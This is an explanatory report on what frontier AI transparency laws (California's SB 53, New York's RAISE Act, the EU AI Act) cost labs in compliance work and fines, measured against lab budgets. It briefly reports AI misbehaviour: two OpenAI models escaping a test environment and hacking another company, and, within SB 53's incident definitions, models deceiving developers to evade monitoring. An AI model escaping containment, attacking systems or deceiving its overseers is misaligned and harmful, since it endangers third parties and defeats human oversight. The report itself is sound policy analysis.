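# Compliance costs and penalties under frontier AI transparency laws, compared with lab budgets

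## Lab budgets and the test for a cost that matters

Frontier AI transparency laws require companies that build the most capable AI models to disclose how they manage serious risks. Developers must publish safety plans, document their models and report incidents, but they do not need government permission before training a model. The European Union adopted such rules in 2024 as part of its AI Act, and California and New York followed in 2025. The state laws apply in full to only a handful of companies, including Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), and the much larger Google and Meta.

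California's SB 53 requires these companies to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and to notify the state of serious safety incidents. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act imposes much the same duties, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report incidents. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

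The two state laws share their central definitions. A frontier model is a foundation model (a general model that developers can adapt to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained or begun training such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Large frontier developers have the heaviest duties.

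Frontier AI transparency laws can cost labs money in two ways, through the work of complying and through fines for failing to comply. Whether either cost matters depends on which decision it might affect. A $1 million fine may well persuade a compliance department to file a report on time, but it is much less clear that it could change a scaling decision, meaning a lab's choice of how much computing to use for its next models, and when. Judging that requires the size of the labs' budgets and a rule for which kinds of cost can change scaling decisions.

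### What a training run costs

A model acquires its abilities during training. Thousands of specialised chips process an enormous body of text, predicting each next piece and adjusting the model's internal numbers (its parameters) after every batch to make later predictions slightly better. A training run is one such computation from start to finish, and it can last for months. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks with checkable answers and the training strengthens whatever led to success.

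The training run cost is the cost of the computing used to train one model. People quote it more often than any other figure about AI spending, but it is a poor guide to a lab's budget because the final run follows many others. Researchers test each design change at small scale, then at a larger one. Some big runs fail or produce models that the lab never releases. Labs also use computing to generate training data, run safety tests and, once a model is on sale, answer customers' requests, which is called inference.

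The research group Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. It derived the inference figure from a reported gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue, treating the remaining 60% as the cost of serving customers. The $4.1 billion covers all research and training, not a single model. Epoch AI also estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training computing in 2024, mostly on experiments and unreleased models rather than on the final runs of models that OpenAI sold.

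The cost of a single run in 2026 is harder to pin down. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, counted wear on the chips and the energy they use. They found that the cost of the most expensive runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected that the largest would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, put yearly growth at two to three and a half times. Anthropic's accounts allow a rough check. The company spent about $6.5 billion on computing for research in the first half of 2026 (derived below). If its largest run took between a fifth and a half of that, the run cost between $1.3 billion and $3.3 billion. Those shares are assumptions, and the half-year may have included parts of several runs. Still, both methods suggest a cost in the low billions, so $1 billion to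 $3 billion is a reasonable estimate for one frontier run.

A legal cost can therefore look different depending on what it is compared with. For example, $30 million is 1% to 3% of the cost of a training run but, according to the accounts, less than a thousandth of what a leading lab spends on computing in a year.

### What the labs earn and spend

Anthropic's finances became public through its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, the prospectus that an American company must file before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added third-quarter figures on 2 November. The annual figures in such a prospectus are audited, but the quarterly ones are not, as Rijo (2026) points out about the statements to the end of September in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

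Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.956 billion, up from $11.555 billion in the second quarter and $1.382 billion a year before, according to Rijo. Its revenue was $4.6 billion for all of 2025 and only $386 million for 2024, according to Parekh (2026), *AI: Anthropic's S-1*. A year-old revenue figure for the company is therefore too low by a factor of about ten. Analysts often use run-rate revenue instead, which multiplies a recent month's or quarter's revenue up to a full year. The third quarter gives a run rate of about $68 billion. This method assumes that revenue stays flat, but Anthropic's grew 47% from the second quarter to the third, down from 144% growth in the quarter before, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. At the third-quarter pace, Anthropic passes the $500 million revenue threshold for a large frontier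 developer in under three days.

Computing is Anthropic's largest expense. The company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The analysis firm Sacra lists $9.863 billion for the third quarter and $18.808 billion for the first nine months. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts the second quarter at $5.6 billion, which leaves about $3.3 billion for the first. Quarterly spending therefore roughly tripled from the first quarter to the third, when it averaged about $107 million a day, or $4.5 million an hour.

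Most of this spending appears to have gone into building models rather than running them. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, estimates that less than a third of the first-half bill went to serving customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts serving at $2.4 billion, or 27% of the total, which is consistent with Downing's estimate. Subtracting it leaves the $6.5 billion for research mentioned above. Kahn also gives $9.7 billion as the cost of computing and infrastructure for research and development, but that cannot be right as described, since it is larger than the company's entire computing expense for the period. It is more likely the whole research and development budget, including salaries and stock awards. The $6.5 billion is the safer figure for research computing, though it may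 include some free use of the models.

Headline losses are a misleading measure of the fine a lab can bear. Anthropic recorded a net loss of $104 billion over nine months, but MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) explains that this was largely because the company's rising valuation raised the book value of its convertible notes. That increase took no cash out of the company. The operating loss was $1.26 billion, on revenue of $33.2 billion and expenses of $34.5 billion, and computing made up more than half of the expenses. Sacra reports that operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the same months.

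The third-quarter operating loss of $567 million is more instructive because of its causes. Anthropic attributed it mainly to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations and to $5.0 billion of computing bought under short-term commitments, which, the company wrote, "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. About half the quarter's computing was bought at this higher price. Some of the $5.0 billion surely went to serving customers rather than to new models. But Anthropic could have waited for cheaper capacity, and it chose to pay more to have it at once, accepting a loss for the quarter as a result.

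Anthropic can afford to do so. Parekh reports that it had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and had raised $141.1 billion since its founding. Nolan's figure of $146.6 billion for the end of September isn't directly comparable because it includes an undrawn credit line. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic "has spent very little money" relative to what it has raised.

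Anthropic's spending commitments, including those signed after 30 September, total about $895.4 billion, almost all of it for computing and infrastructure. MarketWatch reports that $69.8 billion falls due by the end of September 2027 and $447.5 billion before the end of 2030, with the rest running to 2045. The $69.8 billion alone slightly exceeds Anthropic's annualised revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that the total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated computing payments. Kahn stresses that many of these contracts bind Anthropic however little customers use its models, while customers can often leave with little or no notice.

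Much less information is available about OpenAI, which has not yet published its own prospectus. Parekh expects it to sell shares only in 2027. Press reports put its 2025 revenue at about $13 billion, and its 2026 revenue will probably be at least that high, given how Anthropic's revenue grew over the following nine months. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI computing at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference combined.

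Google and Meta report as groups and do not publish separate accounts for their AI labs. Google's parent, Alphabet, had revenue of about $403 billion in 2025 and capital spending of about $91 billion. Meta had revenue of about $201 billion and capital spending of about $72 billion. Early in 2026, both told investors to expect far higher capital spending that year. This spending differs from Anthropic's computing expense because Google and Meta mostly buy their machines and spread the cost over years of use, while Anthropic mostly rents. Their machines also run search, advertising and, in Google's case, a cloud business whose customers include Anthropic. The group figures can therefore be used to judge what the parent could pay if fined, but not what its AI lab costs.

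| Company | Measure | Amount | Period or date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Revenue | $4.6 billion | 2025 | Audited, as reported by Parekh |
| Anthropic | Revenue | $16.956 billion | Third quarter of 2026 | Unaudited filing, as reported by Rijo |
| Anthropic | Computing and infrastructure expense | $9.863 billion | Third quarter of 2026 | Unaudited filing, as reported by Sacra |
| Anthropic | Computing for research | About $6.5 billion | First half of 2026 | Estimate, by subtraction |
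| Anthropic | Cash, short-term investments and credit line | $146.6 billion | 30 September 2026 | Unaudited filing, as reported by Nolan |
| Anthropic | Purchase and lease commitments | $895.4 billion | As of and after 30 September 2026, payable to 2045 | Company filing, as reported by MarketWatch |
| OpenAI | Revenue | About $13 billion | 2025 | Press reports |
| OpenAI | Share of the world's operational AI computing | 10% to 15% | End of 2025 | Estimate by Epoch AI |
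| Alphabet (Google) | Group revenue | About $403 billion | 2025 | Audited |
| Alphabet (Google) | Group capital spending | About $91 billion | 2025 | Audited |
| Meta | Group revenue | About $201 billion | 2025 | Audited |
| Meta | Group capital spending | About $72 billion | 2025 | Company results |
| Any leading lab | One frontier training run | About $1 billion to $3 billion | 2026 | Estimate |

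### Which costs can move a scaling decision

Suppose a lab is choosing between spending $5 billion and $10 billion on its next generation of models. It expects the smaller programme to bring in $8 billion and the larger one $14 billion, after the cost of serving customers. The smaller would make a profit of $3 billion and the larger $4 billion, so the lab picks the larger. If a new law costs the lab $10 million whichever programme it runs, the profits fall to $2.99 billion and $3.99 billion, and the larger programme is still better by $1 billion.

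The $10 million cancels because it is on both sides of the comparison, and $100 million would cancel too. Let V(C) be the value a lab expects from spending C on computing, and let F be a fixed legal cost. The lab chooses C to maximize V(C) − C − F. It increases C until the last dollar spent adds only one dollar of value, and F does not appear in that condition.

A legal cost can change the choice in three ways. One is a lump sum so large that the project becomes unprofitable or the lab can no longer finance it. In the example, a fixed cost would have to exceed $4 billion before the lab gave up both programmes. If the law attached the cost only to the larger programme, it would have to exceed that programme's $1 billion advantage, and $10 million is one hundredth of that. A smaller cost could matter if the lab's financing is limited. A lab that can raise at most $10.005 billion cannot pay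 for both a $10 billion programme and a $10 million legal bill. But because computing comes in small units, such a lab would trim its programme by $5 million, or 0.05%, rather than fall back to the smaller programme.

Investors' tolerance sets the limit here. MarketWatch cites Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, who thought his estimate of Anthropic's value could fall from $1.42 trillion to $1.27 trillion if the company spent more than $600 billion on AI resources before 2031 and revenue did not keep up. This is one analyst's model, but it suggests the order of magnitude at which investors begin to adjust.

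The same lump sum matters far more to a small developer. A start-up with a $50 million programme and a thin expected profit may not start it if doing so brings a $10 million lump-sum cost. This supports a revenue threshold such as the $500 million in the two state laws, and it makes complaints about fixed compliance costs stronger when they come from small companies than from large ones.

A charge that grows with the computing used works differently, because it is higher for the larger programme. Suppose the law charges a fraction t of the lab's spending on computing. The smaller programme then yields a profit of 3 − 5t billion dollars and the larger 4 − 10t, and the two are equal when t is 20%. At 10%, the profits are $2.5 billion and $3 billion, so the lab still chooses the larger programme. Above 20%, it chooses the smaller one. Most labs can choose from a whole range of sizes, and there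 even a modest charge has some effect, since the lab stops adding computing when the last dollar spent on it brings in 1 + t dollars of value, rather than one dollar. If, for example, value rises with the logarithm of computing, the most profitable programme shrinks in proportion to 1/(1 + t), and a 3% charge cuts it by about 2.9%.

A fine can take this form even though it is not a tax. Lawyers and legislators have used three kinds of ceiling on fines. A flat cap is a fixed sum, whatever the size of the company. A turnover-linked ceiling is a percentage of worldwide annual revenue, and a compute-linked ceiling is a percentage of the cost of the computing used to train the model. A flat cap behaves like the $10 million in the example. A compute-linked fine behaves like the charge t, provided the lab expects to pay it. A turnover-linked fine falls in between, because it rises with computing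 only to the extent that more computing brings in more revenue. If the lab in the example expected to lose 3% of its revenue for certain, the payoffs would drop to $7.76 billion and $13.58 billion, and the profits to $2.76 billion and $3.58 billion. The larger programme's lead in profit would narrow from $1 billion to $820 million. Erasing that lead would take a loss of nearly 17% of revenue.

The last way a law can change a lab's choice is by forbidding or delaying a project. If the law forbids the project, the lab takes its next-best option and, in the example, loses $1 billion. For a delay, assume that only the larger programme has to pass a review before release, and that each day of waiting costs the lab $20 million. Fifty days of review would then cancel the larger programme's advantage, even without a fine. If both programmes had to pass the review and lost the same amount per day,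 the delay would not affect the comparison, just as the fixed cost did not. It would still push back the whole plan, and timing is a large part of a scaling decision.

The example treats the value of a programme as a known number, but that value is always uncertain. Anthropic told investors that it could not promise its revenue would grow at all. An uncertainty of several billion dollars in V(C) will usually be far larger than a legal cost in the millions, and a lab that wants to hedge against disappointing demand can adjust much larger items than its compliance budget. The uncertainty also means that some labs will at some moments be nearly indifferent between two plans, and a small legal cost could in principle decide the choice, though a change in the price of chips would be as likely to do so.

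### Expected penalty, incremental compliance cost and cost of delay

A maximum fine is a ceiling, and few companies that break a rule pay the ceiling. The usual measure is the expected penalty:

expected penalty = p × n × f

where p is the probability that the authorities impose a fine for a given violation, n is the number of violations, and f is the fine for each. The reasoning goes back to the economist Gary Becker, who argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that a rational offender weighs the gain from an offence against the punishment multiplied by the chance of suffering it. With a 20% chance of a fine, five violations and $1 million for each, the expected penalty is $1 million.

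All three factors in the formula are hard to estimate. A new law has no enforcement record from which to estimate p, the probability of a fine. That probability also depends on someone noticing the violation, an authority bringing a case, and the case succeeding. Under a flat cap per violation, the number of violations, n, may matter more than p or f. If a lab publishes one defective safety plan and uses it for a year, a court could count one violation, one for each model released under the plan, or one for each day, depending on how it reads the statute. The fine per violation, f, is usually a maximum, and courts impose less. The formula also leaves out consequences other than fines, such as private lawsuits, lost contracts and closer attention from regulators later.

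The other side of the comparison is the incremental compliance cost, which is what the law adds to the cost of the safety and documentation work a lab would do anyway. If a lab already spends $30 million a year on testing its models and writing up the results, and would spend $32 million under the law, the incremental cost is $2 million. This matters for frontier labs because much of what the transparency laws require resembles what some labs did voluntarily. Anthropic has published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to the abilities of its models, since 2023. A law passed in 2025 did not cause the cost of writing that policy, but it can add the cost of meeting a legal deadline or having lawyers check every sentence for liability.

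A lab can always choose to comply, so if compliance costs $2 million, the law costs the lab at most $2 million, however large the fine. A lab that considers only money will choose the lesser of the expected penalty and the incremental compliance cost. In the example above, the expected penalty is $1 million, so the lab would save $1 million by breaking the law. If the fine were ten times larger, the expected penalty would be $10 million and the lab would comply, raising the burden on its scaling plans from $1 million to $2 million. Large fines can get labs to comply, but whether compliance slows them down depends on what the law requires.

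The one big exception is a duty that delays a model's release, because a lab loses revenue and competitive position for each day it holds the model back. No lab publishes a figure for this loss, but Anthropic's accounts give a sense of its scale. Third-quarter revenue was about $184 million a day, and Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, notes that more than 80% of current revenue comes from models six months old or less. Had Anthropic released those models late, it would have lost only part of that revenue, because it would have kept selling older models and some customers would have waited and paid later. If a delay reduced daily revenue by even a tenth, a purely illustrative figure, the loss would be about $18 million a day and would exceed the $10 million of the earlier example in about thirteen hours. Anthropic would also have to keep paying much of its computing bill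 during the delay.

It is harder to put a dollar value on competitive position. Mowshowitz blames Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly on the quality of its models, which he thinks had slipped relative to OpenAI's and others'. Some observers also pointed to a seasonal dip in demand, and Nolan reports that price reductions and discounts cut revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. If Mowshowitz is even partly right, falling behind for a few months reduces a lab's sales immediately. He also reads the prospectus as a plan to speed up Anthropic's research with AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. On that view, a lost month costs more than a month's revenue, because the lab also starts its next model later and with weaker tools.

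The most extreme case occurred in the United States in June 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone worldwide. The order was an export control unrelated to transparency, and it imposed no fine, but Anthropic lost all sales of both models for as long as the order kept them off the market.

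## California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A year earlier he had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. SB 1047 would have required developers to prepare safety measures and a full shutdown switch before training and to hire outside auditors every year, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, but SB 53 contains none of those requirements.

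The documents that SB 53 does require cost about the same however much computing went into the model. Once a model has passed 10^26 operations, a training run ten times larger needs the same report. Compliance is therefore roughly a fixed cost, like F in the earlier example, which dropped out of the comparison between a smaller and a larger programme.

### The work, item by item

The longest document is the frontier AI framework, which only large frontier developers have to write. The law, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025), lists ten subjects for it. These include the thresholds a developer uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it applies in response, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of using its models internally. A catastrophic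 risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

Developers must follow their own frameworks, review them at least once a year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification. The law sets no minimum standard for what a framework promises. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Ziosi (2026) lists the required level of detail among the questions California still has to settle. In practice, safety researchers write the thresholds, security engineers write the section on model weights, and lawyers review all of it because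 the state can enforce what the framework promises.

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give seven basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, which takes an afternoon. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps they took under the framework. A developer can put all this in its system card, the document that labs usually publish with a model to describe its abilities and safety tests.

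A large frontier developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. These summaries are confidential and due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and reports in writing. The people who ran the assessment would most naturally write the summary, and a lawyer would review it.

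Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that two OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and hacked another company without triggering the law. Most labs will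 probably file few reports or none in a typical year. The recurring work is for security staff and lawyers, who must decide against a deadline whether each security breach or odd piece of model behaviour meets the definition.

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. This group is small, partly because late amendments narrowed who qualifies, as Winshell (2025) found in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Frontier developers may not retaliate against these employees for reporting serious dangers or violations, and must tell them their rights. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update each person who uses it every month, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. Human resources staff and employment lawyers do most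 of this work.

SB 53 also imposes smaller duties on developers, who must describe and justify any redactions in published documents and keep the unredacted versions for five years. Law firms suggest more work than the law strictly requires. Kumayama, Levi and colleagues, in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, advise companies to start by analyzing whether the law applies to them. Glassman, in *California's SB 53*, suggests staff training, new contract terms for outside evaluators, and dashboards to track releases and incidents.

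### What the work costs

Nobody appears to have published a dollar estimate of what SB 53 costs a developer. The legislature's fiscal estimate, in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), covers only the state's own costs. The nearest substitute is the US Department of Commerce's estimate for a proposed quarterly survey of large-model developers, which was not specific to California. The department estimated that the survey would take 5,000 hours a year in total and cover at most 15 companies. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, calculated that this comes to 333 hours per company, or about 83 a quarter. Three trade associations told the department that its figure was much too low. The head of a payments company guessed that each firm would spend $570,000 to $815,500 a year. At 333 hours, that would be at least $1,700 an hour, so the guess must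 be based on far more work. Rinehart also asked three chatbots to act as a compliance officer, and their first-year estimates, which are little more than guesses themselves, ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours.

SB 53 requires more than a survey, so compliance should take more hours. The table below gives rough estimates for a lab that already has a published safety policy and system cards, and that releases eight new or substantially modified models a year. All the hours are assumptions. Each of the framework's ten subjects takes 150 to 400 hours in total, of which the law adds 50 to 150 if the lab is adapting an existing policy. Writing a system card takes 200 to 600 hours, of which the law adds 25 to 75, mostly for legal review. The internal-use summaries take 50 to 150 hours a quarter, a range around the Commerce Department's figure of 83, and labs had little reason to write them before.

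| Duty | Who does the work | Total hours, first year | Hours the law adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework and annual review | Safety researchers, security engineers, lawyers | 1,500–4,000 | 500–1,500 |
| Transparency reports for eight releases | Evaluation and product teams, lawyers | 1,600–4,800 | 200–600 |
| Four summaries of internal-use assessments | Safety researchers, lawyers | 200–600 | 200–600 |
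| Incident triage and reporting | Security staff, lawyers | 300–1,000 | 200–600 |
| Whistleblower channel and notices | Human resources, employment lawyers | 300–800 | 200–600 |
| All duties | | 3,900–11,200 | 1,300–3,900 |

The added hours amount to no more than two full-time employees. At $300 to $600 an hour, the total cost is $1.2 million to $6.7 million, and the incremental compliance cost is $0.4 million to $2.3 million. Those rates are high compared with the $100.61 an hour that California's economists used for lawyers when they estimated the cost of a privacy rule, but frontier labs pay far above ordinary wages, much of it in stock. The framework should take less time in later years because the lab only has to review it.

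The table leaves out the largest item, the testing itself. Before release, labs pay for staff, outside evaluators and computing to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. There seems to be no public dollar figure for this work at any frontier lab. SB 53 doesn't prescribe any tests, so a lab that would have run them anyway pays nothing extra. The law could make testing more expensive in one situation, when a lab wants to cut back on tests that its framework promises. The lab must then either run them anyway or change the framework and publish a justification within 30 days.

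Delaying a release could cost a lab more than the paperwork. The law has no waiting period, but the transparency report has to be ready when the model is released. If holding back a model costs Anthropic $18 million a day, as in the earlier illustration, a three-hour delay for legal review would cost about as much as the highest estimate for a year of added staff time. The added risk of delay is small, though, because a sensible lab will start the report early and was going to publish a system card at launch anyway.

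The state's costs are much better documented. The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) lists two positions and $618,000 a year for the Office of Emergency Services. It also lists eight positions for the Department of Justice, at $2.2 million in 2026–27 and $2.1 million a year after that. The California Assembly's *2026-27 Assembly Democratic Budget Plan* approves both requests. California therefore planned to spend $2.8 million in the first year on reading the documents and enforcing the law, which is probably more than a leading lab would spend on the extra work of complying.

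### What labs published before the law

The small incremental figures depend on the claim that frontier labs already did most of this work, which good evidence supports. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy and releases a system card with each new model. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. In SB 53's findings, the California Legislature stated that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Google, for example, made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card some weeks later, a delay that SB 53 would now forbid for a new frontier model.

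Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it, and wrote that the requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed, naming Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. The bill's sponsors similarly told legislators that the requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". Both had reasons to play down the burden. The sponsors wanted votes, and a company that already does the work gains when the law makes its rivals do it too. But the documents that labs have published support the claim for those labs.

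Since SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, Anthropic has maintained two documents where it used to have one. The new one, the Frontier Compliance Framework, covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. It also sets out the tiers used to judge models' abilities, how the company protects model weights and how it responds to incidents. Anthropic describes much of this as an evolution of what it had done for years. Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains a separate, voluntary document that may go further than the law or differ from it, so Anthropic can promise less in the legally binding document than in the voluntary one. The company intends to use the new framework for other legal requirements as well, which would spread the cost of writing it over several laws.

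Labs were not previously required to send the state regular summaries of internal risk assessments, report incidents by a deadline, or give whistleblowers monthly updates, and they did nothing closely comparable voluntarily. These tasks account for nearly half of the added hours in the table's lower estimate.

The comparison with past practice may still understate the cost in future years, because without the law a lab under pressure from competitors might have stopped publishing. Anthropic warned in 2025 that labs could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. If a lab would have done so, SB 53 costs it the money it would have saved, and the public benefits correspondingly more from the law.

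### The penalty and the count of violations

SB 53 makes a large frontier developer liable for a civil penalty if it fails to publish or transmit a compliant document, makes a false or misleading statement that the law prohibits, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. The amount depends on "the severity of the violation", with no minimum and a maximum of $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

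A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must report incidents and publish the basic transparency report, but the penalty clause sets no fine for failing to do so. The $1 million penalty doesn't cover the whistleblower rules, which are in the Labor Code. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, ask the court for an order to stop it, and recover attorney's fees. Statements in a framework can also expose a developer to liability under other laws. Kumayama and colleagues mention California's False Advertising Law, under which the state can seek up to $2,500 per violation.

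The law does not define a violation, but its wording suggests how to count most types. The clause refers to failing to publish "a compliant document", so each missing or deficient document looks like one violation. The law requires a transparency report for each new model, so a lab that skipped the report for eight models would have committed eight violations. Each unreported incident would also be one violation, as would each false statement, on the most natural reading.

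Breaches of the framework are harder to count. If a framework promises an outside test before every release and the lab skips it for eight models in a year, a court could treat this as one violation, with a maximum fine of $1 million, or as eight, with a maximum of $8 million. If the lab also skipped a second promised safeguard each time, the count could be sixteen. The Attorney General could argue for the higher count by citing the provision that courts should construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes.

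There is little support in SB 53's text for counting each day as a separate violation, which would raise the maximum penalty for a single year-long violation to $365 million. The California AI Transparency Act, which covers the labelling of AI-generated content and sits in the preceding chapter of the code, expressly makes each day a separate violation at $5,000. The legislature included no such rule in SB 53. A longer violation can still lead to a larger fine, because the amount depends on severity, but the fine would stay within the $1 million ceiling.

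California courts have sometimes counted very large numbers of violations under consumer law. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. Courts in such cases consider how many people the company misled and how often. That approach suits a law with a cap of $2,500 per violation, where a low count would make the penalty meaningless. SB 53's cap is 400 times higher, so counting every reader of a misleading framework would produce absurd sums. California's Supreme Court also requires penalties to be proportionate, based on factors that include the defendant's ability to pay. Courts are therefore most likely to count SB 53 violations by document, model or incident, and the main uncertainty is how finely they would divide up breaches of a framework.

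The same fines are a much larger share of revenue for some companies than for others. The table compares the fines with the revenue of a firm just over the $500 million threshold and with Anthropic's annualised revenue of about $68 billion.

| Amount | Share of $500 million | Share of $68 billion | Time for Anthropic to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental compliance cost, $0.4–2.3 million a year | 0.08%–0.5% | 0.0006%–0.003% | 3 to 18 minutes |
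| One maximum fine, $1 million | 0.2% | 0.0015% | 8 minutes |
| Eight maximum fines, $8 million | 1.6% | 0.012% | 1 hour |
| One violation counted daily for a year, $365 million | 73% | 0.5% | 2 days |

For the smaller firm, one maximum fine equals about 17 hours of revenue. Its compliance bill may be higher than the table shows, because a firm that has only just crossed the threshold may have no published framework to adapt. If it had to start from scratch, the estimates above would put its first-year cost at $1.2 million to $6.7 million, or 0.2% to 1.3% of revenue. That expense would be noticeable but hardly ruinous for a company that can afford to train a frontier model. The threshold also counts affiliates' revenue, so a small lab inside a large group is a large frontier developer from the start.

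The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, which gives fast-growing labs some relief. If SB 53 had been in force in 2025, Anthropic's 2024 revenue would have kept it below the threshold, even though it was selling some of the most capable models in the world.

### Too heavy or too light

The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, told legislators in a letter that the bill demanded "an impractical level of detailed planning and documentation" for misuse scenarios that were often speculative. It argued that this would divert money from innovation, especially at start-ups, and that transparency reports could reveal business secrets or help attackers. Some of the letter does not apply to the law that passed. For example, it criticized a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, whereas the final law counts operations and revenue. The argument about start-ups is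 also weak, since companies below $500 million in revenue don't have to write a framework. The objection about secrets is more serious. The law lets developers redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but competitors can infer from even a justified redaction that there is something to hide.

Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, offers a friendlier criticism in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. It approves of the law's design but warns that the quarterly internal-use summaries, which companies must file even when nothing has changed, could become "bureaucratic sludge". Developers may choose another reasonable schedule, which weakens this complaint. The summaries are also a small burden for a company, at 200 to 600 hours a year. The greater danger is that the state's two new staff members at the Office of Emergency Services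 could spend their time filing routine documents.

Other critics think the law asks for too little. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, quotes Newsom's remark that the bill "does a little, not enough". It objects that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. That dependence directly affects the probability of a fine, p in the earlier formula. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the legislature had dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030 and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Both changes reduced the chance that anyone outside a lab would learn of a violation.

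The figures support the claim that the cap is trivial for the largest labs, since a leading lab could pay the maximum for eight violations out of an hour's revenue. Such a lab may still obey the law, because compliance is also cheap and a public lawsuit by the Attorney General could hurt the lab more than the fine by reducing customers' and investors' trust. But the threat of a lawsuit would be nearly as strong a deterrent if the cap were $100,000. The claim that the duties are burdensome has less support, at least for labs that already published frameworks and system cards.

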